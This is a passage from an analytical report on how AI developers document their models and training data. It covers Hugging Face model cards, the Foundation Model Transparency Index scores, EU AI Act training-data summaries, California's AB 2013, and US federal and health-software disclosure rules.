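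Language models can draft a record from a paper's prose. In the CroissantMiner study, people checked answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rated 83 percent fully correct, although seeing the model's answer first may have made them more generous. Invented information accounted for about a tenth of the errors, or 1.6 percent of all ratings. More often, the model gave an incomplete answer or put correct information in the wrong field.

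The best of the 24 systems in the study's main test scored 0.71 out of 1 under stricter marking, and newer models may do better. With this kind of drafting, software could also fill in biases and limitations by default, greatly reducing the work for researchers who have already described them in a paper. But those researchers could then skip the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to encourage.

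## What AI developers disclose voluntarily

The formats for describing AI models make details of training data and known failures optional, so developers' published records show how much they disclose voluntarily. Most popular open models now have a model card and a stated licence, but far fewer have a named training dataset, and almost none have published energy figures. The best-known commercial developers disclose more about safety tests than about their data.

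### Model cards on Hugging Face in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43 percent) had a model card, and those models received 90.5 percent of all downloads. The cards may have attracted some of the downloads, but developers with many users also have more reason to write a card.

The researchers searched each card for keywords to find out which sections it had:

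| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training was the only one of these sections that most developers filled in, but it often didn't describe the training data. About 40 percent of the training sections gave technical settings, and 33 percent described the data. So only about a quarter of the cards described the data in this section, or about 10 percent of all the models, counting those without a card.

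The share of model cards with a limitations section was falling. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89 percent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production". A disclaimer warns users but can also protect the developer, so the risks of disclosure are unlikely to discourage developers from including one. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score per test, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues made central to model cards.

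Software generated most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 contained text from a template in AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and generate part of its card. Developers apparently wrote the section themselves in the other 97, or 0.3 percent of all the cards examined. As with much Schema.org markup, a software default produced information that few publishers would have added on their own.

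### Whether a better card brings more downloads

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether users reward good documentation. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before it added the cards with downloads in the three weeks after, using 92 similar models as a control group.

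To stop the most popular models from dominating the result, the researchers divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average. They then estimated the effect like this:

```
effect = change for models with new cards - change for control models
```

The new model cards went online in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the new cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

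The researchers suggest that the US Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both batches, and the control group should have corrected for a general lull. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because one or two suddenly popular models could shift the average of 16. Downloads are also a noisy measure of interest. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that automated software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses, and a better card would not affect those downloads.

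Downloads rose by about 12 percent on average across all 42 models. If the true gain is anywhere near that, spending 40 minutes on a card is well worth it for a developer who wants more users. But the developers did not write these cards, so the cards probably did not reveal private data sources or unpublished failures. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of clear documentation without testing whether developers gain from disclosing something risky.

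### Licences, datasets and energy use since 2025

Model cards have become more common since 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67 percent of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face had one, and that the median card was 238 words long. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports cards for all but two of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its training data and code may still be private.

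Two other studies checked individual fields. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to convert the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into CycloneDX records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted dataset labels on 1.92 million models, including those with hardly any downloads.

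| Field | Share of models | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 85% | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Chae and colleagues |
| Licence | 73% | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Erfan and colleagues |
| Training datasets | 39% | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Erfan and colleagues |
| Training datasets | 7.1% | 1.92 million models | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |
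| Energy use | 0.02% | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Erfan and colleagues |

The two figures for datasets differ mainly because they cover different models. Only about 3 percent of the models on Hugging Face had more than 100 downloads, and their developers seem to document them much better than the rest. Even 39 percent may overstate how much is public, because many developers adapt someone else's model and some may name only the data they added.

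It is unclear whether disclosure has improved. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 159,000 models, in which 14 percent disclosed their training datasets and 32 percent their licences. Both shares are less than half of what Erfan and colleagues found, which suggests improvement, but Erfan and colleagues left little-used models out of their sample. Disclosure of datasets would instead appear to have declined if the 14 percent is compared with the 7.1 percent for models of every kind.

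A model may name a licence without including its text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* also checked a smaller set of 6,664 models for the full licence text and found that 93 percent had no licence file.

Only 19 of the 97,940 models have an entry for energy use. The number may be too low, because Hugging Face's own field is for carbon emissions and the program may not have recognised those figures. But even if the program missed nine out of ten entries, the share would be only 0.2 percent. Developers can use the carbon field to report the emissions in grams, the source of the figure, the type of training and the location. *The Hidden AI Race* (2025), which used these figures to study environmental impact, had to exclude many cards that lacked the required information.

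Software can also make documentation look more complete than it is. Every record in Erfan and colleagues' study had all the required fields, because the program fills in items such as the format version and serial number itself. But on average, the records contained only 19.5 percent of the information that belongs in a model card. Almost all had a description, but the researchers found real content in only 211 of them. Some of the missing information may be in the cards' prose, in a form the program could not convert.

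Prose documentation can also be uninformative. Chae and colleagues found safety information in 75 percent of the most-downloaded models' documentation, but much of it was general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content". Users cannot learn from such a warning which failures the developer found or how it tested for them. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 percent included technical details, such as the model's architecture, and about 60 percent included uses that the developer advises against.

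### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Many leading commercial models can't be downloaded, so studies of Hugging Face miss them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers their developers. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can build other products on. The index scores each developer on 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

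*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 34 indicators for the resources used to build a model, including data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including test results, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle any disagreements. Companies can respond before publication, which raised their 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average.

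Researchers have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Meta's Llama 2 ranked first and Amazon's Titan Text ranked last in the first edition.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| **Source of information** | Researchers collected public information | Companies submitted reports | Companies submitted 7 reports; researchers compiled 6 |
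| **Indicators** | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 revised, 55 new |
| **Average score** | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| **Highest score** | 54 (Meta) | 85 | 95 (IBM) |
| **Lowest score** | 12 (Amazon) | – | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

Companies' scores varied widely in 2025. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, scored 95, 72 and 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, just above the two lowest scorers.

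### Whether companies became less open in 2025

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions and then fell by 17, but changes in method account for much of both movements. In 2024 the researchers kept the indicators but began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This suggests that asking companies directly and ranking them publicly can get them to disclose more, at least for a while.

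In 2025 the researchers changed most of the indicators and made several of them stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. The researchers used public sources to compile reports for companies that did not submit one, and these scored only about half as high as the reports companies submitted themselves. Outsiders cannot find unpublished facts, and companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive.

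The set of companies also changed. Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only 5 or 6 points. Mistral lost 37 points, while the other eight lost one or two on average, despite the stricter indicators. IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16 points, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The 17-point drop is therefore poor evidence that companies in general became less open.

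The evidence of a retreat is better for individual companies. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These companies had evidently been able to disclose such facts and then chose not to.

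### Training data compared with safety tests

Some developers release a new model with a system card, a long document that covers the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The index draws on system cards, technical reports, policies and the companies' own submissions, but does not give system cards a separate score. The table shows the share of points that selected companies earned in four areas in 2025. "Data sources" covers how a company acquired its data. "Data contents" covers the size, languages and subjects of the data, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce them.

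| Company | Data sources | Data contents | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| **Average of all 13** | **31%** | **15%** | **32%** | **37%** |

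Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and safeguards than about training data. Meta and DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, disclosed slightly more about the contents of their data but little about safety. IBM raises the averages considerably; without it, the average for data contents would be 8 percent. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points in that area.

These scores cover models from 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the companies have since released newer ones. OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss is consistent with these scores, as it describes the training data briefly and in general terms.

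Companies often publish test results because they help sell a model. Twelve of the 13 companies published results for their models' abilities, but only four published results at launch from risk tests done before release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's legal liability. OpenAI and Anthropic reported them anyway, perhaps because they want a reputation for taking safety seriously.

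Secrecy about training data also makes the test results less useful, because the data may include the test questions and a high score may partly reflect memorization. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests of their models' abilities.

### Why developers leave gaps

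Developers may leave out information about training data because they fear copyright lawsuits, want to protect trade secrets, find it too much work, think few readers are interested or have no common format to use. On Hugging Face, the licence and dataset fields both have a standard format and can each be filled in with a single line. Among models with more than 100 downloads, 73 percent list a licence but only 39 percent name a dataset. Neither typing time nor the format can explain that gap. Users need to know the licence before they build on a model, whereas fewer of them may care about the dataset's name, and disclosing it is riskier for the developer. Some datasets also have no public name.

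The work involved is an even weaker explanation for why large companies don't disclose more. One company told the index team that it was too busy to prepare a report. But *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) notes that AI companies already track the computing power they use to train their models. Publishing that number would take very little work, yet in 2025 only two companies in the index, IBM and Writer, disclosed it for their final training run.

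A common format helps companies that already want to disclose. When the index team supplied sample answers in 2025, the companies' reports became more uniform, and IBM followed the samples closely. But most of the companies the team contacted did not take part, even though it offered them the same template. Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions has not led to widespread reporting either.

Wan and colleagues consider copyright litigation one reason companies don't disclose their data sources. It may not be the only one, because companies should be willing to name data they have paid for, yet only IBM did so, despite many press reports of licensing deals. Confidentiality clauses don't fully explain this, since the index generally gives the point to companies that clearly say a contract prevents disclosure. Listing licensed sources might still create legal problems if it drew attention to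 data a company had used without a licence.

Trade secrecy is the reason companies give most openly. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators: the information was proprietary, and it wanted to protect its "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, saying that details of training data could help someone plant harmful material in the sources, and that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Google did not mention copyright, but a company at risk of being sued would be unlikely to mention it.

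Disclosing computing power carries no copyright risk, yet companies earned only 26 percent of the points in that area on average, and those whose models probably used the most computing power were the most secretive about it. Competition therefore seems to discourage disclosure even where copyright is not a concern. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models, earned 75 percent of the points for basic model information but no more than 33 percent for data sources. Their secrecy about data could reflect legal risk or the competitive value of the data, and the index cannot separate the two.

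The evidence that companies disclose more when they have interested readers is mixed. In 2025, companies that sold mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that served both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have more reason to ask about data and safety. But reports that companies submit themselves tend to score higher, and all four business-focused companies submitted one, compared with only two of the seven mixed companies. Amazon, one of the four, scored just 39. The group's average may also overstate how much such companies disclose, because one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

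Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of safety terms in the documentation of the 500 most popular models on Hugging Face. The developer's identity predicted the number of terms much better. Meta and Google tended to use more of them, and Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. Counting terms is a crude way to measure quality, but the result suggests that company habits matter more than pressure from users.

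In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide whom a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope's. They cite Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which the company writes for governments, security teams and other AI developers. This example suggests that a company will publish unflattering facts when particular readers can use them. Authors who want to know whether a model was trained on their books are also particular readers, but they could use the answer to sue the developer.

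The risk of exposure therefore explains the gaps in leading companies' disclosures better than labour or format does. Another test would be whether these companies give business customers, under a confidentiality agreement, the information they leave out of their public documents. If they do, they already have the information, and the obstacle is publishing it. For the many small developers on Hugging Face, the most likely explanation is that few of them expect to gain anything from filling in the dataset field.

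### What fully open developers gain

IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures. But these priorities may partly reflect what each company stands to gain or lose from disclosure. In its advertising, IBM tells businesses that some models are "trained on pirated data" and presents its own as trustworthy. A company confident in its sources can use disclosure to make its rivals look worse. No evidence yet shows how many sales this has brought IBM.

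IBM may also have fewer secrets to protect. It estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer, the only other company to disclose a model's cost, estimated its own at $7 million to $8 million. A developer that spent far more might worry more that disclosure would help its competitors.

Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. In 2025, open-weight models without such data received more downloads than fully open-source models for the first time. The figures, which come from detailed checks of popular models, reflect changes in what people download as well as in what developers disclose. Small models for classifying and searching text dominated the earlier period, before image generators and large language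 models took over. Users may value open data but still choose a more capable model without it.

This is less of a problem for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its OLMo language models together with their training data and code. Other scientists can search the data to find out where a model might have learned something, or retrain the model with part of the data removed. Ai2's purpose is research, so it benefits from this work even if few people use OLMo as a chatbot. The index leaves out nonprofits because their practices differ from those of companies. Ai2 shows that full disclosure is technically possible, but a company that needs to sell access to its models would weigh the disadvantages differently.

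## Platforms, buyers and laws that could reward or require disclosure

Search engines could reward markup because they controlled traffic that publishers wanted. Platforms that host or sell AI models also control access to customers, and large buyers such as governments can choose which models to buy. Governments can also require disclosure by law, as the European Union and California now do for training data. Since 2025 the United States has required something like a model card for AI tools in certified health-record software, though the requirement is about to end.

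### Hosting platforms and cloud catalogues

Hugging Face is the closest thing to a search engine for AI models. Its filters and rankings rely on the fields in a model card's header, so a missing field can make a model harder to find. A user who filters by licence will not see models without a licence label, and 27 percent of models with more than 100 downloads don't have one. A test score that appears only in the card's prose is not included in the public rankings.

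The reward for naming training data is weaker. Users can look for models trained on a particular dataset, which helps a researcher who has one in mind. This doesn't much help a company that wants to avoid models trained on pirated books, because an empty field doesn't show whether a model used them. The field mostly benefits developers who trained on well-known open datasets, who had little to lose by disclosing them.

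Hugging Face does not require any of these fields, so the only penalty for leaving them blank is lower visibility. A model with an empty header still has its own page, and anyone can download it. It is unclear how many people use the filters, and a developer whose users arrive through direct links or recommendations may lose nothing. Hugging Face could make the fields compulsory, as NeurIPS did for its authors, but a developer that objected could move its files to another site more easily than a researcher could replace a NeurIPS paper.

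Companies that run cloud catalogues have more bargaining power over commercial developers. Services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Model Garden let business customers use many companies' models through one account, so a listing can bring in a lot of sales. But the cloud companies evidently don't require developers to publish details of their training data in return. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's, yet both developers scored zero on disclosure of what their training data contains in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

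The cloud companies may ask developers for more in private, but that would not help authors or outside researchers. Amazon and Google also scored zero for disclosing the contents of their own training data, so they would be asking suppliers for facts that they do not publish themselves. For now, these catalogues offer developers no visible reward for revealing their training sources.

### US federal purchasing

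The US government does demand documents from companies that sell it language models, but mainly to check for political bias. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. That December, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out how they should do it. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy. According to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, vendors must provide at least:

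- an acceptable use policy
- model, system and/or data cards
- resources for the people who will use the model
- a way for those users to give feedback

The reward is a federal contract, which a vendor may lose by breaking the new terms. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises vendors to study the new clauses because of the risk of termination. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and under the memo they also had to review existing contracts, GovExec (2025) reported. For individual purchases, the Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05 Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) instructs contracting staff to include the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

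This is a much stronger reward than appearing in Hugging Face's filters, but it does little for training-data disclosure. The "and/or" in the list suggests a vendor can provide a model card without a data card, and a model card may describe the data in one vague sentence. The memo also discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical material such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An agency checking for political bias also has no particular reason to ask whether the developer used pirated books.

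Agencies often buy models through a reseller, which may know little about how the developer made them. The memo acknowledges that in these cases the information available "will depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer", according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Each agency must also determine that a model complies, and it is unclear how many will test models themselves rather than accept the vendor's documents.

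The documents go to the agency, so authors and researchers may never see them. But a vendor that has written a model card for one customer can publish it at almost no extra cost, so federal purchasing might increase the number of public cards without making them more revealing.

### The EU's summary of training data

Unlike these buyers, the European Union's AI Act requires a public document. Since 2 August 2025, a company releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training data. For models released earlier, companies generally have until August 2027. The summary must appear on the company's website and on all of the model's public distribution channels by the day of release, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. A developer that distributes a model through Hugging Face must therefore also post the summary there.

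The template is a six-page Word document with mostly narrative fields, so the answers are not machine-readable. The finished summaries come in several formats. The Swiss AI Initiative published a PDF, Hugging Face made a dynamic web page that was hard to export, and the image-generation company Bria linked to a PDF on Google Drive.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found developers' summaries hard to locate and compare. They used search engines, chatbots and a manual search of developers' websites, but still worried that they had missed some. They recommended more structured questions and a central portal with an online form, and advised developers to improve their pages' metadata so that search engines could find the summaries. Unlike Schema.org, which gave publishers a format and let them choose which facts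 to include, the EU specified the facts without providing a format that software could easily use.

#### Compliance before and after enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could not penalise anyone during the first year. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, although several of them had released new models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

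Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers were stalling. Each may also have been waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary, because the first developer to do so would reveal more than its competitors had.

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries and 20 more that the lab thought were missing. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. All six companies that had published no summaries in January had published at least one by then.

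These companies already had the same legal duty in January, so the duty alone was evidently not enough to make them comply. They probably complied later because enforcement was approaching, though some may have just needed time to prepare.

The figures do not give an exact compliance rate. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and a developer may believe one summary covers several related models. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, but it has published single documents for whole families of models. The 80 also include summaries for some older Microsoft models that do not need one until 2027.

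According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The European Commission chose companies that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine. Breaking the underlying rules can cost a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover.

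The requests may have had some effect. In early August, the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but none from Alibaba.

#### What the summaries contain

Blankvoort and colleagues also developed a way to grade the summaries. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. Each check scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important checks carry more weight. The scores produce one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it).

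By early December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

The researchers scored optional fields as if they were mandatory because they wanted to reward developers who went beyond the minimum. A low grade therefore does not prove that a company broke the law, and the AI Office might accept a summary that received a C.

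The omissions they describe are still serious. The template includes a question about which websites the developer crawled, but in August the lab reported that no company had named any. Most companies said they used Common Crawl but not which edition, so website owners couldn't check whether it included their pages. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain point, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Readers can't tell from either phrase what the company did.

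Some answers did not address the question at all. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model closely resembles the EU template. In it, Microsoft answered a question about training data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The document scored 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness, though Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant it as the official summary.

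The highest grades went mostly to small or publicly funded projects. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's family of models, scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. The French developers of Pleias and OpenLLM also scored high, as did Bria, which says it trains only on licensed data. These developers probably risk little by describing their sources. OpenAI's and Anthropic's graded summaries all received a D+ for usefulness.

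The law has led companies with more to lose to publish something, but mostly vague answers, so exposure and disclosure are still linked. The invented AI developer from the disclosure model shows why. It would lose $53,000 by publishing an honest list of its sources. If a missing summary could bring a $1 million fine, the honest list would be cheaper than silence once the chance of the fine rose above 5.3 percent. But a vague summary might cost only $1,000 to write, so the developer would still prefer it to the honest list unless the chance of a fine for vagueness were above 5.2 percent.

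It is not yet clear how strictly the AI Office will treat vague summaries. If it pursues only companies that publish nothing, the number of summaries could keep rising while authors learn very little from them.

A company that discloses a lot voluntarily may still not comply with disclosure law. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 transparency index, which showed that they could describe their data, but the lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models or two of Writer's Palmyra models. The companies may have published the information elsewhere, posted the summaries where the lab did not find them, or disagreed that these models needed summaries.

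### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, including the types of data, how the developer obtained and cleaned the data, and whether it contains personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. The law does not provide a template or require a machine-readable format. It also sets no specific penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

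Orr (2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*) found that the first disclosures were vague. OpenAI's statement lists only broad categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, data labelled by people, and user data. The EU's template at least asks for the names of datasets and websites, though companies have often failed to supply them.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block AB 2013 a few days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that forced disclosure violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

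The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that much of the supposedly secret material came from other people. This is only a partial answer to xAI, because a company's choice of items for a dataset can be a valuable secret even if every item is public. But AB 2013 asks only for a high-level summary. If OpenAI's short statement is enough to comply, a company can obey the law without revealing much of that choice, which weakens xAI's case but also makes the law less useful.

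In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, finding only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and told the court in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The appeal was still pending at the end of October, and the law remains in force.

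In Europe, xAI has published summaries for two of its Grok models. The AI Accountability Lab gave both a C for usefulness, compared with a D+ for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, OpenAI and Anthropic were working to comply with AB 2013. A company's attitude to a disclosure law therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it discloses.

### Source attributes in US health software

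US health software is the longest test so far of compulsory model-card fields. Hospitals' electronic record systems often come with AI tools that, for example, warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or predict which patients will soon return. A federal office, ONC, certifies these record systems, and in February 2024 its HTI-1 rule added requirements for the predictive tools supplied with them.

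From January 2025, vendors had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users of each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance, and how the vendor would maintain it. For example, a hospital with many elderly patients could check whether a sepsis tool had been trained mostly on data from younger ones. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

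Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of US hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. Hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, so few vendors could do without certification. ONC could therefore add model cards to the certification requirements without persuading each vendor that they were worthwhile. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule, but it went ahead, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*.

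In December 2025, less than a year after vendors had to start providing the source attributes, ONC proposed abolishing them. In the proposal, HTI-5, ONC said the attributes had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removed only 14, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it still abolished the source attributes and the risk-management duty. Its effective dates are in late December 2026 and on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

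There appears to be no independent study of how often clinicians looked at the attributes or whether they changed anyone's decisions. ONC's complaint about usefulness may be right, since a doctor with a waiting patient is unlikely to read 31 fields about an alert. But the most likely readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor these tools. They might consult the information only a few times a year, and it could still be useful to them even if clinicians rarely read it. Counting how often each kind of user opened the fields, and conducting interviews at a few hospitals, would have provided much better evidence than the absence of proof after eleven months.

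Vendors may leave the descriptions in their software, as many websites left FAQ markup in place after Google stopped rewarding it. Without the rule, they have less reason to update the descriptions when they change a tool. An outdated performance figure could be worse than none, since a hospital might rely on it.

### Rewards compared with duties

The table compares the possible rewards and legal duties from the developer's point of view.

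| Arrangement | Main readers | Benefit to the developer | Penalty for not disclosing | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's fields | People choosing a model | A place in filtered searches and rankings | Lower visibility | Easy for a model's size, hard for its training sources |
| Cloud catalogues | Business customers | None visible for revealing training sources | None visible | None visible |
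| US federal purchasing | Government agencies | A contract | Loss of the contract | Each agency decides |
| EU summary | Copyright holders, researchers and the public | None beyond lawful access to the EU market | A fine of up to 3% of turnover | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | None | No specific penalty | None before publication |
| Health source attributes | Clinicians and hospitals | Certification | No certification | Unclear |

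Duties work better than rewards for the few large companies that lead AI development. In Europe, all six of the prominent companies went from publishing no summary to publishing at least one within a year. But the EU's duty applies only to general-purpose models, and the AI Accountability Lab's lists cover fewer than 130 summaries, including missing ones. Regulators could never check all of the about two million models on Hugging Face, whereas a small reward or a software default can reach any developer who uploads one, so rewards are better suited to the very large number of small publishers.

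Neither approach guarantees accuracy. The lab can judge whether a summary answers the questions, but it can't compare the answers with the training data. Some rewards depend on accuracy. For example, a publisher can lose sales because of a false entry in ads.txt, but a false list of training sources would not make a model work worse.

A regulator can make lying riskier in ways that a platform can't. The AI Office can demand internal information, and Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who prepared the data may know that a published list is false even if no customer could tell. In the disclosure model, these powers and channels raise q, the chance that someone exposes a false record. They may also encourage lawyers to make every answer as vague as possible, because a vague answer is hard to prove false.

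Rewarding disclosure tends to produce information that people use. Google had no reason to keep showing star ratings in search results if searchers ignored them, whereas a law can keep requiring a form that nobody reads. But a platform will reward only the disclosures its own customers want. A model-hosting platform's customers want to know a model's licence and test scores. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books is not a customer, and her interests may conflict with those of the developers who supply the platform. A law can require disclosure for her benefit even if no business would gain from providing it.

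Orr argues that people who want to contest a developer's decisions need to know why it chose its data as well as what it chose. For example, a crawler's rules can favour older, well-linked websites in English, and even a full list of sources would not explain this. Documents written after the data is chosen also tend to present a messy series of choices as an orderly plan. Reasons are even harder than sources to put into machine-readable fields, so a law that required them would probably lead to more prose.

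### The case for voluntary standards and the reply

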